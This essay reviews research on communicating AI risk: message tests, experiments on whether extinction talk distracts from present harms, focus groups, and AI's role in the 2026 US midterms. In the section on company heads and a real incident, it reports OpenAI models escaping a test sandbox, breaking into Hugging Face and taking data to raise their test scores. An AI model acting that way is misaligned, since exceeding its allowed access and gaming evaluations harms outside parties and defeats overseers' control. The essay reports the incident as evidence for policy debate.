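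Others want less talk of extinction. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, although one of its committees did not rule out a catastrophe.

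### Jobs first, extinction last

Trippenbach and colleagues tested their advice with the forced-choice test described earlier, in which 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages on six themes.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents tended to pick messages about inequality, mental health and extinction as the least compelling, and extinction came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The three messages about children did about equally well, so their wording seems to have mattered less.

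Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so its score is precise, but another writer might have written three better messages about extinction.

The test only ranks messages, so the lowest-ranked message could still change more minds than the highest-ranked one. Suppose a message about jobs raises the share of readers who worry about unemployment from 70% to 71%, while a message about extinction raises the share who worry about extinction from 20% to 30%. Readers could easily find the jobs message more compelling because it repeats what most of them already think, even though the extinction message changed ten times as many minds. In Johanna Roniger's experiment, which did measure change, an article about catastrophe raised the perceived risk.

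The researchers campaign on the issue, and two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, but this does not obviously bias them towards the result. They believe the extinction risk is real and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had reason to hope that such warnings would work on others. However, they also wrote the messages, and their theory predicted which ones would fail.

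The ranking also depends on which dangers are on the list. In *Study Report*, Travis M. describes a survey for the website Clearer Thinking in the same month, in which 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 possible problems with AI. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, and none of these was among the six themes in the Seismic test. Jobs came fourth. The survey had no item on children's access to harmful content, so it can't be used to check the high score for children. On average, people were at least "somewhat concerned" about superintelligence and every other problem except the suffering of AI systems. A theme can therefore come last in a forced choice even if people worry about something close to it.

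People who rated one problem as serious also tended to rate the others as serious, with an average correlation of 0.48. This is evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among dangers, but some people may give high ratings to everything. Only an experiment can show whether drawing attention to one danger reduces concern about another.

### Whether extinction distracts people from present harms

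Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people. The first and third took place in the United States, and the second in both the United States and Britain. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, about either existential risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits of AI. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in style.

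Headlines about existential risk led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's.

| Rating of present harms | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
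|---|---|---|---|
| How capable AI is of causing them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| How likely they are within ten years | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| How significant they would be | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

After correction for the number of tests, only the increase of 0.18 was clearly more than chance. The drop of 0.42 came close and is the only sign of distraction in the table. But the third experiment deserves more weight, because it had more participants and each rated every statement instead of one picked at random. Its margin of error runs from a drop of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a drop as large as 0.42 is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

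Another result suggests that people hadn't thought very hard about extinction. Participants reasonably considered present harms more likely than existential ones, but they rated the two as about equally significant if they happened. Anyone who had pictured the end of humanity would probably have rated it as far more significant than biased software.

University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi as saying that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" The experiments support that advice for ordinary conversation. Readers can worry about two things at once, but legislative hearings have limited time, and research money spent on one problem can't be spent on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes this distinction, citing an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential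 plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms. Counting what legislators debate and what funders pay for would test that claim better than another survey of newspaper readers.

A longer text can change other opinions. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society less favorably and were less confident that testing could make AI safe. The Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit a change than no change, were about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. The results were inconclusive for opinions on whether humans might lose control of AI.

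The result for AI's effect on society is the most reliable, because participants answered the same question before and after reading. For safety testing and loss of control, the two surveys used different questions, so some of the apparent change could come from that difference. The analysis also did not compare these readers with a group that had read something else.

If the drop in confidence is real, it creates a problem for campaigners, who often ask for mandatory safety tests. A reader who learns that AI is extremely dangerous may decide that no test could catch the danger. In the extended parallel process model, the message would raise perceived threat but lower response efficacy. A speaker who wants mandatory tests should therefore explain what the tests could detect and what they could miss.

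Hou and colleagues mainly wanted to learn whether humanlike language affects opinions about AI. They had another 718 people read neutral explanations of recommendation systems or of the models underlying chatbots. Some versions described how the systems "think", and others described their mechanisms. The wording had little or no immediate effect on readers' opinions. Speakers therefore probably lose very little by not calling a model deceitful or power-hungry, and they avoid inviting an argument about whether machines have motives.

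### Company heads or a real incident

In the dial tests described earlier, Engagious got better results in the second round, when it replaced the warnings from company heads with the Hugging Face incident. Those warnings had failed with conservatives, but liberals had found them fairly convincing.

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took information that helped them score higher on the test.

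Most participants had not heard of this, and many were horrified. The successful script had four parts, in this order:

1. Current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy
2. An emerging problem: the Hugging Face incident
3. Future problems: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to gain control over others, and AI becoming a threat by itself
4. Government action: federal tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports, a "kill switch", tighter export controls on chips, state laws if Congress does nothing, and more local control over data centres

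This script starts with everyday concerns and then warns of a threat to humanity, so a campaigner can use both. Engagious had planned from the start to use current problems to make the later warnings more credible, but it had not expected to need a real incident as well. In the first round, concerns about jobs and children apparently got people's attention without making a catastrophe plausible to conservatives. This counts against the idea that concern about everyday harms will spread to larger ones by itself.

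These focus groups have no published sample size, so their results are useful only for deciding what to test. The firm doesn't mention trying the script in a different order in its summary, so a script that began with the incident might have worked just as well.

Participants' comments on policy help explain some of their reactions. Conservatives distrusted "more regulation" as an idea but grudgingly accepted specific measures. Liberals liked the measures, but some expected companies to ignore them or government to enforce them badly. Conservatives worried more than liberals about China obtaining advanced chips. Some conservative men feared the United States would restrain itself while China did not, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

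Engagious also tested an opposing script, which promised rapid progress in health, food production and the economy. Participants doubted many of its claims, including that AI would be an endlessly patient tutor for children. The firm presents this script as the opposition's, so AI companies could probably write a better one.

A real incident also avoids some doubts about motive. A listener who thinks Altman exaggerates to sell his product can dismiss his prediction, but will find it harder to dismiss a break-in that the victim reported to the police before knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI later admitted that the models were its own, which embarrassed the company.

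The incident is good evidence for only part of the script. It shows that models can escape a test environment and attack an outside company without anyone telling them to, but not that they would try to harm people or that a later model could defeat everyone who tried to stop it. The immediate damage was limited. Booth reports that experts disagreed about what the escape revealed. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads a company that tests models for deception, took it as a warning about more powerful systems. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute pointed out that the environment was not truly sealed, because OpenAI had let the models connect to a service for downloading software.

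A speaker can use the incident honestly by saying that it happened, that it makes loss of control easier to believe, and that extinction remains a prediction. MIRI would probably agree with the last point, since it wrote in 2024 that the abilities it fears most can't be demonstrated until it is too late. If that is true, the best available evidence will always show less than the full danger, and someone will have to explain the rest of the argument.

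### Explaining AI as pattern-finding

The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to talk about social issues, gives nearly the opposite advice. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in huge amounts of data. It also advises campaigners to say that AI isn't conscious, explain how people are involved at every stage, and give concrete examples of harm, especially to marginalised communities. For example, a police force that uses past arrests to decide where to send patrols will send more officers to neighbourhoods it already over-policed.

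FrameWorks found that many people think of AI as objective, or as a force that acts by itself, and blame any harm on a few bad users. People who think this way see little need to regulate the companies. In focus groups, the definition led people to talk about AI as something humans make and control, which could strengthen their belief that they can do something about it.

The fieldwork is old for research on AI. According to the methods supplement, FrameWorks Institute surveyed 7,867 Americans between July 2022 and March 2023, starting before the release of ChatGPT. It held its group discussions in August 2023 and its last interviews in August 2024. The surveys compared each message about AI and bias with no message, so they can show that explaining bias teaches people something about it, but not that this works better than warning about some other danger. In August 2026, a month after the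 Hugging Face incident, the institute turned its advice into a guide for campaigners, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI*.

The advice can lead people to the wrong conclusion. Some participants began by saying that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over, but seemed reassured when they read that it isn't conscious. FrameWorks Institute counts this as a success, because people whose existential fears have moved to the background can concentrate on what they control. The statement is probably true, but it doesn't justify their reassurance, because a system can break into a company's computers without being conscious.

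The claim that people are involved at every stage also needs more care than it did in 2022. People chose to build OpenAI's models and run the test, and they could have built a better environment for it. But nobody directed the thousands of actions the models took over the following weekend. Campaigners can still make the useful point that companies and governments decide what to build and under what conditions, without implying that someone is always directing the models.

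### When an effective message misleads

Every message leaves things out. When a speaker fears that AI could cause human extinction, leaving that out misleads people if knowing it would change how they judge the request or the speaker. The table applies this test to things such a speaker might say.

| What the speaker says | What is true | Does it mislead? |
|---|---|---|
| "Chatbots can harm children, and this law would protect them." | The law would protect them | No |
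| "Losing your job is the biggest danger from AI." | The speaker thinks extinction is a bigger one | Yes, about the speaker's view |
| "This law is about protecting children." | Its main effect would be to limit the training of powerful models | Yes, about the law |
| "AI isn't conscious, so it can't take over." | The speaker thinks it could take over without being conscious | Yes, about the danger |

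The first speaker may hope the law will also help prevent a catastrophe. That is no more dishonest than supporting a cycle lane for both safety and the climate. The third speaker is asking people to support something without telling them what it does. If voters find out later, they may feel cheated, even if they would have supported the limits on training had someone asked them openly.

Effective messages can also mislead campaigners about what they are achieving. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that tests and audits introduced to protect children will grow into protection against catastrophes, though they warn that such efforts may stall at measures like age limits. A law requiring companies to check a chatbot's effect on teenagers before selling it would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because the models escaped during a test inside OpenAI. Money for retraining workers would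 not have prevented it either. A campaigner who fears loss of control therefore has to check that the law would apply to models still inside the company, whatever danger the leaflet describes.

Chen's reporting law passes that test. As Booth explains, the laws in California and New York cover only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose what had happened. This gap is reason enough to support the bill, even for a reader who thinks the risk of extinction is nonsense. The bill also answers Soares's worry that small requests look fishy, because the size of the request matches the evidence.

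How much Chen owes her readers beyond that depends on what they rely on her for. If she testifies about one bill, she can stick to what the bill does. If she gives a public lecture on the risks of AI and leaves out the one she considers the worst, her audience will leave with a false idea of what a computer scientist thinks. She should also answer truthfully whenever anyone asks, including a reporter whose headline might hurt the campaign.

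Candour also requires speakers to convey how sure they are. Soares can honestly say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, because he believes it. Someone who puts the chance at 10% would be exaggerating if they said the same, but they can give their own estimate and add that many experts think even that is too high. Likewise, people who care most about present harms can argue that extinction is unlikely and that bias deserves more attention, but they can't truthfully suggest that no serious scientist fears extinction.

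Holding back also has a practical risk. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, part of the story was that executives sounded calmer in public than in private. Opponents could tell the same story about a campaign group that talks publicly about jobs while its staff talk privately about extinction.

Chen could protect herself with two sentences near the end of her message: "I also worry that a future system could escape and never be brought back under control, though many of my colleagues disagree. This bill is worth passing either way." Some readers would stop reading and decide she was a crank. The rest would know what she thinks and why she is asking, and could still call Senator Ruiz about an incident nobody disputes.

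## From public concern to political pressure

Politicians feel pressure over an issue when people seem ready to vote, donate or complain because of it. A senator whose voters all believe AI is dangerous can still ignore their concern if she expects them to vote on the cost of living. In the United States, far more people worry about AI than seem ready to act on that worry. The main exception is the fight over data centres, which reached the ballot in the November 2026 midterm elections.

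### How much AI mattered in the midterms

Polls disagree about how many votes AI influenced. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But in an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Free Press Journal, *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*).

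Both results can be true. Cygnal seems to have counted only people for whom AI mattered most, while NBC counted everyone for whom it mattered a lot. An issue that is every voter's fifth concern would be a major factor for all of them without being anyone's main one. NBC also asked about AI and data centres together, so its 56% includes people who mostly care about their electricity bills.

Most other polls put AI well below the economy. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters, most named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). When Pew let voters answer in their own words, the second most common answer after the economy was government ethics, at only 9%, so AI can have scored no more than that. AI regulation ranked higher in a September Emerson poll, just after immigration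 and gasoline prices, according to UA.News' *Emerson ranked war with Iran first among voting factors*. A list of issues can remind people of a subject they would not have raised themselves.

AI has probably become more salient since June 2025, when people ranked it below unemployment and mental health, but the survey questions asked then and since differ too much to measure the increase.

Politicians respond to what they think voters care about, and few senior congressional staff expected AI to be a top issue. In a spring survey reported in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), they picked the three issues they thought would matter most to voters. 93% chose inflation and the cost of living, and 6% chose AI or data centres. They might answer differently after the Hugging Face incident and the election.

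### Why so much worry produces so little pressure

Many people expect AI to eliminate jobs but don't worry about losing their own. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79% of Americans think AI will reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years. But *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) finds that only 27% of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, up 7 points in a year. These findings are consistent, since AI could destroy millions of jobs without affecting most people's. People who expect to lose their own jobs have a strong reason to press politicians about it, while those who expect only strangers to lose theirs may feel sorry for them but vote on other issues.

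Political parties have also given voters little choice on AI. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) searched party leaders' Facebook posts since 2020 and the main parties' latest national programmes in the United States, Germany and Italy, and found little mention of AI or automation in either. The researchers think parties hold back partly because they don't know who the long-term winners and losers will be, and so don't know whose votes they would be competing for. When a factory moves abroad, the losers often live in one town and know who they are. The paper cites earlier work that found promises to protect workers helped candidates less when the threat was automation than when it was offshoring or immigration.

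Data centres removed most of these obstacles. People who live near a proposed site know that it may bring higher bills, water use and noise. When the question is on the ballot, people who would never have raised it can vote on it without waiting for their party to take a position. As Mills reports, the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local contests, and the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that voted for restrictions.

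The votes on data centres took place where enough people already objected to force one, and Ohio alone held 21 of them. The results don't affect how a company trains or tests its models, and developers can build in another state. But people objected to more than the electricity use. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought voters were angry less about any one thing AI was doing than about a world that seemed "less and less in their control". If he was right, data centres may have been the only part of AI they had a chance to vote against.

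### The petition experiment

Battiston and colleagues also tested what happens when a politician does take up the subject. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 adults in the three countries, following a plan they had registered in advance. A control group of 3,304 read nothing, while everyone else read one of three short speeches about AI and automation by an invented politician.

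The optimistic speech predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the effects uncertain and promised to do both. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, which took the same positions as the speeches.

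The first row of the table gives the control group's answers. The others show how far each speech moved them, in percentage points.

| Speech | Wants politicians to intervene | Would sign any petition | Would sign the optimistic one | Would sign the balanced one | Would sign the pessimistic one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% | 12% | 16% | 17% |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 | −1.3 | +0.6 | −2.3 |
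| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 | −3.4 | +1.3 | −1.4 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 | −0.9 | +0.8 | +0.9 |

The paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", is true of only two of the three speeches. The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention but barely changed willingness to sign. The margin of error was roughly 2.5 points, so the speech could have raised willingness by as much as 3 points or lowered it by nearly 2.

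The other two speeches reduced signing by similar amounts. The optimistic speech mainly reduced support for the petition to protect workers, as one would expect if good news makes people complacent, while the balanced speech mainly reduced support for the petition to promote AI. A campaigner who wants stricter rules would mind losing support for the worker protection petition much more.

Both drops were clear only in the United States, where each was 5.1 points. Both speeches also lowered support there for the petition to protect workers by about 5 points. The drops in Germany and Italy were between 1.4 and 3.0 points and could be due to chance, but so could the differences between the countries.

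Among people over 65, the pessimistic speech raised willingness to sign the petition to protect workers by 7.7 points. The researchers looked at many subgroups, so some would stand out by chance, but this result is about four times its standard error. Most of these people have presumably retired, so evidently people can act on a warning about jobs without fearing for their own.

About 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did, or roughly one in fifteen of those who had said they would. Of the 320 people who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The researchers scale the 3% up to 6.8 million American signatures, but this assumes that every American would be given a link to the petition, as participants were at the end of a paid survey.

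The survey company would not allow the link next to the question, so it came on the final screen, when people may have wanted to finish. Signing also meant giving up the survey's anonymity. Most importantly, the researchers could not match signatures to speeches. The 3-point drops are therefore in what people said they would do, and the experiment can't show whether any speech changed the number who signed.

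When 2,991 of the participants answered a second survey about two months later, their views on policy no longer depended on which speech they had read.

### What the speeches leave mixed together

Each speech combined a prediction with a politician's promise to deal with it, so the results don't show that optimistic forecasts cause complacency or that pessimistic ones don't cause fatalism. People who read the optimistic speech may have decided that AI would turn out fine, or that the politician was handling it. The balanced speech predicted nothing definite, yet it reduced signing just as much, which suggests that the promise or the uncertainty may have mattered more than the optimism.

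The pessimistic speech also contained a promise, but signing did not fall. Perhaps the worry the speech caused offset the reassurance from the promise. We can't tell without testing a pessimistic speech that promises nothing. Such a speech would also test fatalism better, because this one told readers that the problem had a solution.

The experiment also does not test messages that name a concrete action. The speeches included no request to the reader, and every group received the same offer of petitions afterwards. To separate these effects, researchers could present each prediction alone, with a promise by the politician, or with a request that the reader sign a petition by a certain day. They would also need to offer the petition link immediately and record who used it. Even then, responses to speeches about wages and jobs might not reliably predict how people respond to a warning about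 extinction.

### What the parties and the money did in 2026

Concern about AI has divided Americans by party much less than most political subjects do. Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms now has $200 million* (2026) reports that in 2025, Pew found about half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while about 10% of each were more excited. The parties differ more when pollsters ask how serious the risks are, as the September polls showed. Republicans also trust businesses to use AI responsibly more than other Americans do, though Gallup found that the share of Republicans with that trust fell from 41% to 35% in a year.

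The parties' leaders moved apart faster than their voters. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats who campaigned against data centres and technology billionaires and won, even in Texas. A Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). However, Climate Power, the group that publicised the poll, campaigns on the issue. It is hard to say how many seats AI won for anyone, because about four in ten voters in the AP poll said they were voting to express opposition to Trump, and the country also had an unpopular war and rising prices.

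Two networks of campaign groups spent heavily on AI policy. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen, wants light federal regulation. Public First wants stricter rules. Its main group raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The totals below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

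| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The win counts are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost his primary in June. After that race, Brockman backed out of a further $25 million donation when OpenAI employees objected, which suggests that a few hundred angry colleagues can put more pressure on a donor than millions of mildly worried voters.

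Hardly any of this money went into persuading the public about AI. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) reports The Intercept's analysis of election filings, which found that $50.7 million went to primaries and only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Leading the Future preferred primaries because it thought money there did more to build candidates' name recognition and shape their approach to AI policy, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

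The advertisements may not have mentioned AI at all. Safe to Say, a website that offers messaging advice to advocates of AI regulation, claims that the two networks spent $175 million on primaries without running a single advertisement about AI. That figure is more than three times what The Intercept found, and it equals the $125 million that Leading the Future raised in 2025 plus the $50 million that Public First had pledged, so it may be money raised rather than money spent. This makes the site a poor source for the claim about advertisements, but the claim is plausible because a group that wants to defeat a candidate will talk about whatever moves the most votes, which was rarely AI. If the claim is right, the campaigns spent tens of millions of dollars to influence AI policy and did nothing to raise AI's salience.

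Some politicians supported AI regulation despite political spending by its opponents. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose.

### Whether a party leader gains or loses listeners

The politician in the petition experiment had no party, and people were surprisingly receptive. The pessimistic speech raised concern about job losses mostly among people who were initially optimistic. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among those who were initially pessimistic. The effects did not differ significantly between left and right.

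A real leader belongs to a party, and the other party's voters would probably be harder to persuade. But Republicans' trust in businesses' use of AI fell while their president was promoting it, so they don't simply follow him on the issue. The obvious way to test the effect of party is to attribute the same speech to a Democrat, a Republican or nobody.

How much a speaker loses by alienating the other party depends on the speaker's goal. A Democratic leader who makes AI a party cause could bring the issue more attention, win elections and hold hearings. Passing a new federal law is harder because it needs 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out. It also needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Someone seeking a law therefore has reason to put a Republican and a Democrat on the same platform, even if each would excite their own supporters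 more by attacking the other. Safe to Say similarly advises avoiding the label "AI safety" because it is becoming partisan, but the site tests its advice only on simulated audiences.

### Whose views a message can still change

Some people oppose AI as a matter of right and wrong, and evidence about its effects may not move them. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* summarises a study by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, who analysed 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024. The headlines moralised AI somewhat more than they did vaccines or genetically modified food, with the sharpest rise just after ChatGPT launched. In representative surveys of Americans, most of AI's opponents said they would not change their minds even if it proved safe and beneficial. A rise of one standard deviation in moralisation predicted 42% less use of AI, and people's moral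 views preceded their lower use by up to 573 days.

The summary goes beyond the evidence when it takes this to mean that opponents are reacting emotionally rather than reasoning, and that their practical arguments are a disguise. People who object to AI art also tend to object to AI companions, but someone can sincerely hold several related objections. An illustrator who believes that companies took her work without permission has a complaint that no safety test would address. People also find it hard to predict how they would react to proof they don't expect to see.

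A majority of opponents is still a minority of the public. In an introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Michael Inzlicht, whose laboratory produced the study, stresses that people who moralise AI are a minority, however loud. Gallup found that 52% of Americans think AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and a message has more room to change their minds.

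Battiston and colleagues found that the drop in willingness to sign came from people who had no clear opinion about AI and jobs beforehand. Undecided people may therefore be the easiest to reach and the easiest to discourage. Committed opponents already think AI is a problem, so a campaign for regulation would do better to ask them what they would sign. Some may refuse to support a modest safety rule because it implies that the technology is acceptable if companies comply.

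### Trust in companies and trust in government

People who agree about the danger can still want different policies, depending on whom they trust to handle it. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Americans who trusted the government were more likely to support regulation, and those who trusted the industry were less likely to. Trust in government and perceived risk each predicted support for banning advanced AI and for slowing its development. People who trusted AI systems themselves were less likely to support restrictions. Limits have to be enforced, so they appeal most to people who think the government can enforce them and companies won't restrain themselves.

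Many Americans trust neither business nor government. Only 27% told Gallup that they trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, and UA.News cites a University of Massachusetts Amherst finding that 97% see some corruption in the federal government. For people who trust neither, the two tendencies work against each other. Correlations like these can't show what would happen if a message changed someone's trust, but they suggest a risk in the popular charge that AI billionaires have bought Congress. That charge gives listeners a reason to want limits and a reason to doubt that Congress would enforce them. Anyone who makes it should also explain who would enforce the rules and how voters could check.
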